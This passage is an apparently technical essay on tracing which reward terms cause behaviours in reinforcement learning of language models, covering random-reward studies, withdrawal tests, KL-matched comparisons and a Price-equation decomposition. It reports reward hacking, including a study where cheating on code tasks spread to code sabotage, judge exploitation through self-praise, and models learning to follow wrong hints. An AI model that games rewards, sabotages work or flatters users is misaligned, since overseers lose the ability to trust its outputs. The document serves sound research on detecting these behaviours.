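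Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a different explanation for the contrast between Qwen and Llama. They suspected that the Qwen models had seen the test problems before, a problem known as contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, both rates were 0%.

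Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding errors quickly destroyed the model's performance. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model recall memorized answers, not reason better.

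Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues combine them, arguing that memorized answers consist of likely tokens and that clipping makes those tokens even more likely. Code could also have played a role, since some of the memorized solutions contained Python. The new test problems differed from the competition problems in more than familiarity. They were long sums with decimal answers, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses in the correct-reward arm. Competition problems of similar difficulty, written after the model's release, would make a closer comparison.

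Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated the accuracy of the untrained models. For *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's summary of the paper gives the disputed baseline as 49.4% as reported and 64.3% under other evaluations.

With the higher baseline, the random reward's gain shrinks from 21.4 to 6.5 points and the true reward's from 29.1 to 14.2. The random reward then accounts for less than half of the true reward's gain, down from nearly three quarters. These figures are rough because the trained models might also score higher under a better evaluation. The 7.7-point difference between the two trained models does not depend on the baseline, so it is useful to compare the arms of an experiment with each other as well as with the untrained model.

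The choice of prompt can change the baseline by a similar amount. In tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with its usual prompt template and 69.0% with no template. A later post by the Spurious Rewards team reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the model's score by 19.4% without any training. Much of what random rewards appeared to teach may therefore be a way of responding that a different prompt can also elicit. This doesn't explain why random rewards would push the model towards such responses.

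Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the optimizer more directly by giving four algorithms random rewards. The performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed roughly the same under RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward, and under REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in reward. PPO and GRPO could substantially raise or lower performance. With GRPO, accuracy rose under one seed and fell under another.

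They also tested GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic method for adjusting a policy in proportion to reward, on a two-armed bandit, a problem with only two actions, which here were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, and REINFORCE did not. Mathematics, memory and prompt templates can't explain this result, because the bandit involves none of them. The result supports the idea that GRPO favours behaviour that is already likely, but the language-model runs conflicted across seeds, which casts doubt on whether this reliably improves accuracy. RLOO differs from GRPO in both normalization and clipping, so comparing the algorithms alone doesn't identify clipping as the cause.

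Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping does not cause the accuracy gains from random rewards. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues had seen. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

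That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares only the typical sizes of the unclipped part and the correction. Under a random reward, the unclipped part averages zero, but the correction may consistently point the same way. The sum of random steps that average zero grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a steady bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would match the accumulated noise after about 17², or 289, steps, which is roughly the length of these runs.

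Chen and colleagues found that, with random rewards, entropy consistently fell when clipping was on and rose when it was off. But accuracy could improve in both cases, so the fall in entropy does not explain the gains. When they trained the same model on harder competition problems, clipping produced no lasting improvement.

They also report gains in two further models, QwQ-32B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. These gains show that the effect is not limited to Qwen2.5-Math, but they are a weak test of the contamination explanation. Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500. QwQ-32B also comes from the developer of the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B provides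 better evidence because it may also be contaminated but did not improve in the same way, which suggests that contamination is probably not sufficient to explain the gains.

Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from random rewards. In a group of G responses with n correct ones, they define the damage as the advantage that correct responses should have received but did not. Its average is

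n(G − n)/G

For a group of 16, this is 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, which helps to explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less. But an accurate reward would give correct responses the same total advantage, n(G − n)/G. On average, the random reward therefore removes the whole signal and leaves nothing to push accuracy up.

None of these studies disputes that GRPO can change a model substantially in response to a reward that carries no information, or that the result depends heavily on the starting model. Correct rewards were more reliable than random ones in every comparison. The studies disagree about whether random rewards raise accuracy on average, and about how much of any rise comes from clipping, memorized answers or a badly chosen prompt.

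Their survey also covers experiments that make the reward progressively less informative. One reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with no reversals. At 50%, where correct and reversed rewards balance, the model did not learn. That run used PPO and a general-purpose model, so it does not contradict the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it is another sign that an uninformative reward does not usually improve a model.

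The increase in code matters more than the accuracy for tracing a behaviour. The next experiment should train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with true and random rewards, each with and without clipping, and count how often the model writes code. Each of the four arms would need many seeds because these runs vary so much. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that future studies include uninformative rewards as a diagnostic control and test several model families.

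### Changing only the training prompt

The reward and the optimizer do not fully determine what a model learns. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned the reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by trying to sabotage code.

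MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed one line of the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. They suggest that when a model learns to cheat against its instructions, it also learns to associate itself with other misconduct, and that permission to cheat weakens this association.

The prompt experiment shows that the wider misbehaviour also depended on the context in which the model earned the reward. Removing the reward for cheating would probably have prevented both the cheating and the wider misbehaviour, so an experimenter who ran only that ablation might have attributed both to the reward alone. If a behaviour appears far from the training task, it is worth adding an arm that changes only the prompt.

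### Limits of placebo rewards

Replacing the real reward with a random one removes information, but it can also cause many more updates. Suppose a model solves a prompt 95% of the time and GRPO samples 16 responses. With the real reward, all 16 are correct in 44% of groups, and those groups contribute nothing to the update. With a coin flip, all 16 rewards are equal in only about 0.003% of groups. The random reward therefore keeps changing the policy on prompts where the real reward would not. Shuffling the real rewards within each group avoids this problem, because it doesn't change groups whose rewards are all equal.

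Noise can also shift behaviour in one direction, even if the optimizer has no bias. Suppose a policy chooses an action 95% of the time (log-odds of 2.94), and a random update raises or lowers the log-odds by 1 with equal probability. The action's probability becomes either 98.1% or 87.5%, for an average of 92.8%. The average change in log-odds is zero, but the rare alternative has risen from 5% to 7.2% on average. Real updates are much smaller, but training applies many of them, so the shift can add up.

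Chen and colleagues prove that, with two actions and no clipping, a small random-reward update lowers entropy on average if the more likely action has a probability below about 0.82, and raises it otherwise. A behaviour that appears under a placebo may therefore come from noise that any optimizer would turn into some change, rather than from a flaw in the optimizer being tested. Repeating the placebo at a lower learning rate for the same number of steps helps show how much of the change depends on update size.

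The placebo also changes which states the agent visits. Like the robot that loses its bonus for approaching a door, an agent trained on random rewards may never reach the place where a habit could develop, even if the optimizer would have produced the habit there under any reward. Starting some episodes there helps in this case too. For a language model, the experimenter can instead start both arms from a checkpoint that already has the necessary skill and switch only one to the placebo.

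## Comparing early and converged policies

An ablation can give opposite results early and late in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on scores from a language-model judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to any response with a chosen quirk, such as praising itself or using particular words, and tried four quirks on each of two datasets. At step 60 the model was not yet exploiting the bonus in any of the eight settings, but it had begun to in two by step 100, three by step 200 and six by step 500. It never did in the other two. Comparing runs with and without the bonus at step 60 would have made the bonus look harmless in every setting.

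### Why training length matters

Some behaviours are stages of learning. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, for example, their mathematics model first wrote more code and later wrote less. If a reward term merely speeds up learning, it can seem to promote such a behaviour at one point and suppress it at another. Let f(t) be the behaviour rate after t steps without the term, and suppose the term makes learning c times as fast. The rate with the term is then f(ct), and the measured effect is

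f(ct) − f(t)

The change in the behaviour's rate is positive while the rate is rising, negative while it is falling, and close to zero once it has settled. A potential-based reward term can produce this pattern because it acts like a set of initial value estimates.

Other behaviours appear only after long optimization. Wang and colleagues link the delay to how often a quirk accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, so the judge's ordinary score initially discouraged it, and the model began to exploit it only at steps 460 and 478. Phrases of blessing in health advice were about equally common in good and bad answers, and the model began to exploit them at step 68. The explanation is plausible, though it is based on only six runs.

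The timing also varies between seeds. *SimHack* defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. When it used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median onset in five others, the estimate was off by about 24% on average. For runs that never reached the threshold, *SimHack* recorded the last step as the onset, which makes late onsets look earlier than they were. Survival analysis is better for comparing arms because it records only that these runs had not reached onset by the last step.

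### Equal steps and equal performance

The numbers in this table are invented. A robot learning to walk temporarily drags one foot. The experiment compares training with and without a bonus for forward progress.

| Step | Success, no bonus | Foot-dragging, no bonus | Success, bonus | Foot-dragging, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0.10 | 40% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 40% | 0.50 | 60% | 0.70 |
| 400 | 60% | 0.70 | 75% | 0.20 |
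| 800 | 75% | 0.20 | 80% | 0.05 |

Policies trained with and without the bonus drag a foot equally often when they are compared at the same success rate (40%, 60% or 75%). When they are compared at the same training step, the bonus appears to raise foot-dragging by 40 percentage points at step 100 and lower it by 50 at step 400. The bonus halved the time the robot took to reach each success rate, and there is no evidence here that it rewarded foot-dragging.

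A developer who can train for only 400 steps should compare the arms at equal steps, whereas someone asking whether the bonus created an incentive for the robot to drag its foot should compare them at equal performance.

Matching policies on performance can hide a real effect if the behaviour improves performance. Suppose the bonus taught the robot to drag a foot, and this kept it from falling. A robot trained without the bonus might reach the same success rate only after it also learned to drag a foot, so the two policies would look identical. If the experimenter suspects this, it is better to match on a part of the task that the behaviour does not affect.

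Experimenters should do the matching separately for each run, by interpolating between neighbouring checkpoints. They should also use different evaluation episodes for matching than for measuring the behaviour rate. Otherwise a lucky set of episodes can influence both the choice of checkpoint and the behaviour rate measured there.

A fitted learning curve helps to distinguish a slower arm from one with a lower ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, model accuracy after an amount of compute C as

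R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

where R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, an arm whose C_mid is twice as large has made 20% of its gain when the faster arm has made 50%. After ten times the faster arm's C_mid, the figures are 96% and 99%.

Khatri and colleagues reverted one design choice at a time in the training recipe of an 8-billion-parameter model and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most variants reached similar performance ceilings at different speeds. In other experiments, the performance curves crossed. Small batches did better at first but had a lower ceiling, while allowing longer responses slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The researchers varied the algorithm and its settings rather than reward terms, but the same curve-fitting method works for any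 variants that share a measure of task success.

A ceiling estimated from a fitted curve is still a prediction. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 study of transfer and scaling, finds that runs with limited compute usually end far short of the plateau. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. The curve also can only rise, so it can't describe a behaviour that appears and then disappears.

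Training for longer is a more direct check. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models trained on an easier dataset hacked less at 400 steps. Since they might have been learning more slowly, the researchers extended every run on that dataset to 800 steps. The hacking rates barely changed, which makes slow learning an unlikely explanation.

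### Equal distance from the starting model

Language-model experiments can also compare arms at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The experimenter computes each checkpoint's divergence on the same prompts, plots the behaviour rate against it, and compares the arms where their divergences match. This shows whether a reward term changed the direction the policy moved or only how far it moved. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares two algorithms this way, varying the KL coefficient to produce policies at many divergences, and finds very similar reward-model scores for both.

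The best-known measurements of this kind come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimized a policy against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

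R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the KL coefficient. Setting the derivative, α − β log d − β, to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times as far. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The formula therefore implies that a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose everything it had gained.

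Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". Suppose an experimenter removes a KL penalty and sees more flattery after 1,000 steps. If the penalty only limited how far the policy moved, the two policies will flatter equally often at equal KL, and the penalized one would probably have become just as flattering if it had moved as far.

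They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings, and later evidence is mixed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization even at the same KL distance. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers stopped every arm early, based on its win rate during training. A KL penalty still raised the final win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% in the smallest of three models and from 44.2% to 52.8% in the largest. Early stopping alone does not explain these gains, but tuning may explain part of them, because the researchers searched for the best penalty strength and the unpenalized arm had no strength to tune.

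Policies with equal KL can exploit the reward to different degrees. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement, so they advise against using KL to compare different optimizers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that avoided over-optimization at distances where a KL penalty had failed. A large change in behaviour can also require little KL. Taking a habit from 1% of responses to 99% requires only 0.99 ln 99 + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99), or about 4.5 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms).

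*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula found in 2022 also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of preference data. In their model, the KL distance worth using grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data adds only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. They tested this with best-of-n sampling and a related reweighting method, not with reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests that two arms whose reward models had different amounts of data may be at different stages of over-optimization when their KL is equal.

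### The withdrawal test

Retraining without a reward term shows whether an agent still learns the behaviour. A *withdrawal test* shows whether an agent that has already learned the behaviour needs the term to keep it.

1. Train with the full reward until a step fixed in advance, or until the behaviour rate has been steady for a fixed number of checkpoints.
2. Copy the whole training state, including the policy, the critic, the optimizer's running averages and any stored experience.
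3. Set the term's weight to zero in one copy and leave the other, the control, unchanged.
4. Continue both for the same number of steps with the same settings, and measure the behaviour at regular intervals.
5. Repeat from several independently trained runs, and compare the copies within each pair.

Suppose the behaviour rate is 0.80 at the split. After 500 more steps, it is 0.30 without the term and 0.60 in the control. Withdrawing the term accounts for only 0.30 of the 0.50 drop, because the rate also fell by 0.20 in the control. Several splits from one checkpoint cannot replace step 5, because they show only how that one policy responds.

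The control matters because policies keep changing even when the reward function doesn't. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often an agent's greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, changed between updates. In two kinds of agent trained on Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for one and 6% for the other. When more than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates a 10% change would take, their median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with every update.

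To look for the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues used a design much like a withdrawal test. They trained agents normally for 50 million frames, then changed one thing, such as fixing the data distribution or freezing part of the network. Churn stayed high unless they froze so much of the network that only a linear function was still learning. A follow-up, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), finds that changes in the values and in the policy amplify each other, and that reducing them improves learning.

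These figures apply to agents that pick the highest-valued action, so a tiny change in their value estimates can switch the action. A language model samples from probabilities, which usually change more smoothly. For both, averaging the behaviour rate over several late checkpoints is safer than using only the last one.

Algorithms such as Q-learning often reuse old steps from a replay buffer. This can spoil a test that withdraws a reward term, because the rewards saved in the buffer still include that term. Freitag and colleagues store the task reward and the behaviour reward separately, so the program can recompute the total whenever the weights change.

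Even withdrawing a harmless term can temporarily change the agent's behaviour. In the two-state loop with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 4 for A and 0 for B, a fully trained Q-table has values of 6 for finishing from A, 4.1 for moving to B and 9 for returning from B. The experimenter then withdraws the term, and the agent happens to try moving to B. With a learning rate of 1, the value of that move becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is higher than the value of finishing. The agent makes two more round trips before the value of moving to B drops below 6 and it finishes again. Plotting the behaviour rate over time shows whether a change is temporary or lasting.

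### When the behaviour persists

The withdrawal test is most informative next to an ordinary ablation that trains without the term from the start.

| Trained without the term | Term withdrawn later | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour absent | Disappears | The agent needs the term to acquire and keep the behaviour |
| Behaviour absent | Persists | The term led the agent to a behaviour that it then kept |
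| Behaviour present | Persists | Something else is enough to produce the behaviour |
| Behaviour present | Disappears | The two routes lead to different policies, or withdrawal disrupted training |

A behaviour that persists after a reward term is removed may be optimal under the remaining reward, either because that reward favours it or because several policies tie. It may also persist because the policy almost never samples anything else. If 99.9% of responses show a habit, only about 1.6% of GRPO groups of 16 contain a response without it. The other groups provide no information about whether dropping the habit would increase the reward.

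An experimenter can create the missing comparison by instructing the model to avoid the habit, then scoring responses with and without it on the remaining reward. If the responses without the habit score as well or better, the habit more likely persists because of a lack of exploration. If they score worse, the remaining reward may favour the habit, or the model may be unpractised at responding without it. A stronger test is to fine-tune a copy of the model until the habit is gone, then train it on the remaining reward. If the habit returns, something other than the withdrawn term supports it.

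### Adding a term after the task has been learned

The reverse design starts with the base reward alone. Once the agent has learned the task, the experimenter makes two copies of it and continues training both, one on the base reward and the other on the base reward plus the suspected term. If the behaviour appears only with the term, the term can produce it in an agent that is already competent. If the behaviour appears when the term is present from the start but not when it is added later, the term probably acted by changing what the agent learned early on.

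Freitag and colleagues use a similar sequence, though their aim is better performance. Their methods, RC-SAC and RC-TD3, adapt two standard continuous-control algorithms to phase in the behaviour penalties once the agent has learned the task. The improvement on robot-arm tasks shows that a finished policy can depend on the order in which the reward terms are introduced. In a navigation task, average success rose from 52.4% to 65.8%.

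The order stopped mattering when the penalties were heavy enough. With three quarters of the weight on the behaviour reward, success on the robot-arm tasks was close to zero in either order, as expected if the penalties outweighed the task reward.

The switch should not come too early. Freitag and colleagues fit a line to the recent task reward and switch when the line's slope stays near zero, provided the agent already earns at least 1.5 times what random actions earn. That condition prevents a switch before learning begins, when the curve is also flat. Switching after 250,000 steps gave worse results than later switches, which all performed about equally well. Two other rules triggered the switch at a fixed level of reward or loss, but training never reached that level on a swimming task.

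After the switch, resetting the networks alone or emptying the replay buffer alone made training less stable, but final performance was similar. This evidence is tentative because there were only two seeds, but it suggests that the networks and the buffer can each carry over what the agent learned in the first phase, which is a reason to copy both in a withdrawal test. Freitag and colleagues compare their agents with ones trained on the full reward from the start. Tracing a behaviour would also require the copy that stays on the base reward, to show the effect of longer training alone.

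### False signs of convergence

A curve can flatten because the learning rate has decayed. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the last tenth of the steps accounts for only 1% of the learning rate summed over training, so almost any measure will look stable by then. To check, the experimenter can continue every arm at a constant rate from a checkpoint saved before the decay.

Learning can also stall because the policy has stopped exploring. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a GRPO run had lost most of its entropy by about step 175, and its test score levelled off at around the same time, while a run with controlled entropy kept improving. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, kept entropy on a planned schedule by discarding some of the sampled responses, and performance improved for up to four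 times as long before levelling off. The earlier plateaus came from limited exploration, and the reward still allowed further improvement.

Healthy entropy does not prove that a policy has converged. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a change to clipping that prevented entropy collapse but not a later stall. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the relation between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task. Low entropy may be correct, since the best policy without a regularizer can be deterministic. A better test is to raise the sampling temperature temporarily in all arms, then restore it. If the behaviour rate settles at a new level, the policy had not converged at the earlier plateau.

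A flat total reward can hide components moving in opposite directions. For example, experiments by Wang and colleagues used a reward that added a bonus of 0.5 for self-praise to a judge's score. If the judge's average score fell from 0.70 to 0.50 while self-praise rose from 10% to 50% of responses, the total would stay at 0.75. Plotting each component separately would reveal the change.

Averages over different kinds of task can hide changes in the same way. In one mathematics run in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000. It fell from 57.7% to 56.2% on medium-difficulty questions and from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. These differences are small, but a behaviour that appears mainly on hard questions could change while the overall score stays nearly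 flat.

The choice of checkpoint can also create a difference between arms. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score from a judge that favours summaries. If the summary rate varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.05 and has a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's score, picking the best of ten raises the measured rate by about 0.5 × 1.54 × 0.05, or 0.04. This bias need not cancel between arms, because removing a reward term can change the correlation. Using the same fixed step in every arm or averaging over the last few checkpoints avoids the problem.

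## Tracing a behaviour through a single training run

Retraining a large model without one reward term can cost as much as the original run. A developer who can't afford that still has the original run's checkpoints, the responses sampled during training and their scores on each reward term. These records can show which responses became more common and on which terms they scored highly, but not how the model would have turned out under a different reward.

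### How reweighting changes a behaviour rate

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat training much as a biologist treats natural selection. An update makes some responses more likely and others less likely, and this shift in the mix of responses changes how often the behaviour occurs.

Let P(x, y) be the probability of drawing prompt x from a fixed set and getting response y before an update, and P′(x, y) the same probability afterwards. Let s(x, y) be 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The ratio

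ω(x, y) = P′(x, y) / P(x, y)

is above 1 for responses that the update made more likely. The new behaviour rate is the sum of P′s, which equals the sum of Pωs, or E[ωs], where E averages over the old policy's responses. The change in the rate T is therefore

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s]

The new probabilities add up to 1, so E[ω] = 1. We can then write E[s] as E[ω]E[s], which turns the difference into a covariance:

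ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is a special case of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. Suppose that 20% of responses contain flattery and an update makes them 1.1 times as likely on average. Then E[ωs] = 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22, the covariance is 0.02, and the rate of flattery rises by 2 percentage points.

The equation holds for any learning algorithm, as long as the old policy could already produce every response that the new one can. To estimate the covariance, the experimenter samples responses from the old checkpoint, divides each response's probability under the new checkpoint by its probability under the old one, and calculates the covariance between these ratios and the behaviour scores.

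This requires the updated policy, so the experimenter could instead sample from both checkpoints and subtract one rate from the other. The covariance is still useful because it is a sum over responses, so the experimenter can see which prompts and kinds of response account for the change. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a method of accounting that does not forecast training.

### One covariance per reward term

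The ratio ω reflects the whole update, so the Price equation alone does not identify the reward term responsible. Under restrictive conditions, however, the covariance splits into one part per reward term. The following derivation starts from the update rule in Soubki and colleagues' simulation, but it is not one of their results.

Take a single prompt with a limited set of possible responses. The policy has a separate adjustable number ℓ(y), called a logit, for each response, and π(y) is proportional to exp(ℓ(y)). With learning rate η, a plain policy-gradient step changes each logit on average by

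Δℓ(y) = η π(y) A(y)

where A(y) is the advantage. The factor π(y) appears because the policy samples likely responses more often and so adjusts them more. If the step is small, ω(y) is approximately 1 + Δℓ(y) − E[Δℓ]. Adding a constant does not change a covariance, so

ΔT ≈ Cov(Δℓ, s) = η Cov(πA, s)

When the total reward is a weighted sum, so is the advantage. Writing Aᵢ for reward rᵢ minus its average under the policy gives

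ΔT ≈ η w₀ Cov(πA₀, s) + η w₁ Cov(πA₁, s) + … + η wₖ Cov(πAₖ, s)

Each regularizer has its own covariance, computed in the same way. A KL penalty acts like a reward of −β log(π/π₀), and an entropy bonus acts like a reward of −α log π.

In the example below, a model can give four responses to a prompt. Two of them end with a summary, and both reward terms have a weight of 1.

| Response | Probability | Summary | Correctness reward | Style reward |
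|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | no | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | no | 0 | 0 |

The covariance is 0.021 for correctness and 0.003 for style. At η = 0.1, the formula predicts that the summary rate will rise from 0.5 to 0.5024, which agrees with an exact calculation to four decimal places. Correctness accounts for seven eighths of the rise.

Comparing average scores would miss that the two terms contribute unequally, because responses with summaries score 0.2 higher on both. The style reward acts through response B, which the model rarely samples, and lowers the advantage of response A. If B had a probability of 0.05 and A a probability of 0.45, the style term would slightly reduce the summary rate at this step while still giving responses with summaries higher average scores.

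Splitting the effect of training by reward term requires small updates without clipping, because clipping depends on the sign of the combined advantage. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scales every term's contribution by the same factor within a group. However, that factor depends on all the terms, so removing one would change the contributions of the others.

Adding up a term's contributions over a run does not give the effect of removing it. Two redundant terms would split the total even if removing either one would leave the final rate unchanged. A term can also be necessary without contributing directly. For example, the bonus that led a robot into a room full of furniture has no covariance with pushing the furniture if the bonus is the same whether or not the robot pushes.

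### Why shared weights break the split

If a policy has a separate logit for every response, learning on one prompt has no effect on another. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a reward can change behaviour in contexts where it never applies.

Suppose a term rewards a certain word, but only when the system prompt asks for a playful style. The model uses the word in 2% of responses with that prompt and 0.1% without it. Because the same weights influence both contexts, an update then doubles the odds of the word in both, raising the rates to 3.9% and 0.2%. On the ordinary prompts, the term scores every response zero, so its covariance with the word is zero and the formula attributes none of the rise there to the term. The original Price equation still gives the correct total, because its ratios come from the network after the update.

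The same thing can happen within one prompt, since raising the probability of one response usually raises that of similarly worded ones.

An experimenter can measure each reward term's effect with a trial update. They copy a checkpoint, compute the gradient from one term on a saved batch, take a small step with that gradient alone and estimate the covariance on the prompts of interest. With plain gradient descent, the total gradient is the sum of the terms' gradients even in a network, so the separate changes should add up to the change from a full step. If they don't, the step was too large, or clipping or the Adam optimizer's scaling made the terms interact. The method requires one extra gradient computation per term at each checkpoint. It measures the effect of only one step, so it cannot replace a run of thousands of steps in which the policy generates its own training data.

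Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it on several training pipelines and models. They argue that measurements would give the field a shared basis for testing claims about how traits spread, which so far rest mostly on qualitative arguments. They ultimately want to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. Testing whether removing such a pressure also removes the trait would require retraining.

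### Models that learned to follow wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues call it *trait hitchhiking* when a trait that the reward does not target becomes more or less common along with the outputs that training reinforces. They first simulated this with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality score, but a trait that was more common among high-quality responses still spread during training, and one that was more common among low-quality responses declined.

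They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic in six arms. In five arms, each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the arm. The sixth arm had no hints. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, whatever the hint. Each arm had three runs of 100 updates, with seeds matched so that every arm trained on the same questions.

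The model answered each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. Its sycophancy score is how often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested that option, minus how often it chose the same option when the hint suggested another. A model that ignores hints scores 0 and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. In the other three arms, changing the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. Averaged over seeds, the sum of the estimated covariances over the 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured change in every arm.

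The difference in reward between copying and guessing explains the pattern across arms. Guessing among the four options earns 0.25 on average, while copying a hint earns whatever share of hints is right. When 25% of hints are right, copying is no better than guessing. At 50%, it earns twice as much, and copying may be easier than arithmetic for a small model to learn when it must answer with one letter. At 10%, avoiding the hinted option and guessing among the rest would earn 0.30, but this advantage is small and the models did not clearly learn to do it.

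In the arms with useful hints, copying was therefore a way to earn the base reward, not just something that occurred alongside rewarded answers. The evidence is from the 18 training runs with different hint accuracies. The covariances are not evidence for this, because they are calculated without the rewards and would have tracked the rise in copying equally well whatever had caused it.

Anyone who wants to use the method later has to save checkpoints often, because when two checkpoints are far apart, a few responses can have enormous probability ratios and dominate the estimate. In a related experiment, Soubki and colleagues sampled 512 responses for each comparison. These were equivalent to between 369 and 485 equally weighted responses for neighbouring checkpoints, but only 6 to 12 for the starting model and the checkpoint three updates later. Early checkpoints are the most important to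 keep because the policy changes fastest at the start of such a run.

### Behaviours measured inside the network

Some researchers measure a trait from a model's internal activity instead of its text, for example to detect intentions that the model does not state. The scoring rule can then change during training, because the same text may produce different activity in the updated network. The Price equation has a second term for this:

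ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is the *selection* term. The other term, *transmission*, is the average change in each text's score, weighted by how common that text is after the update.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a 2-billion-parameter model learning school mathematics. They tracked 15 internal features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler components. Before training, five features correlated positively with correct answers, five negatively, and five hardly at all. To keep the scoring rule fixed, they measured the features at one layer and trained only later layers. For the ten correlated features, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, so their sizes matched too. Most of these features stopped changing after three to five updates, while accuracy continued to improve.

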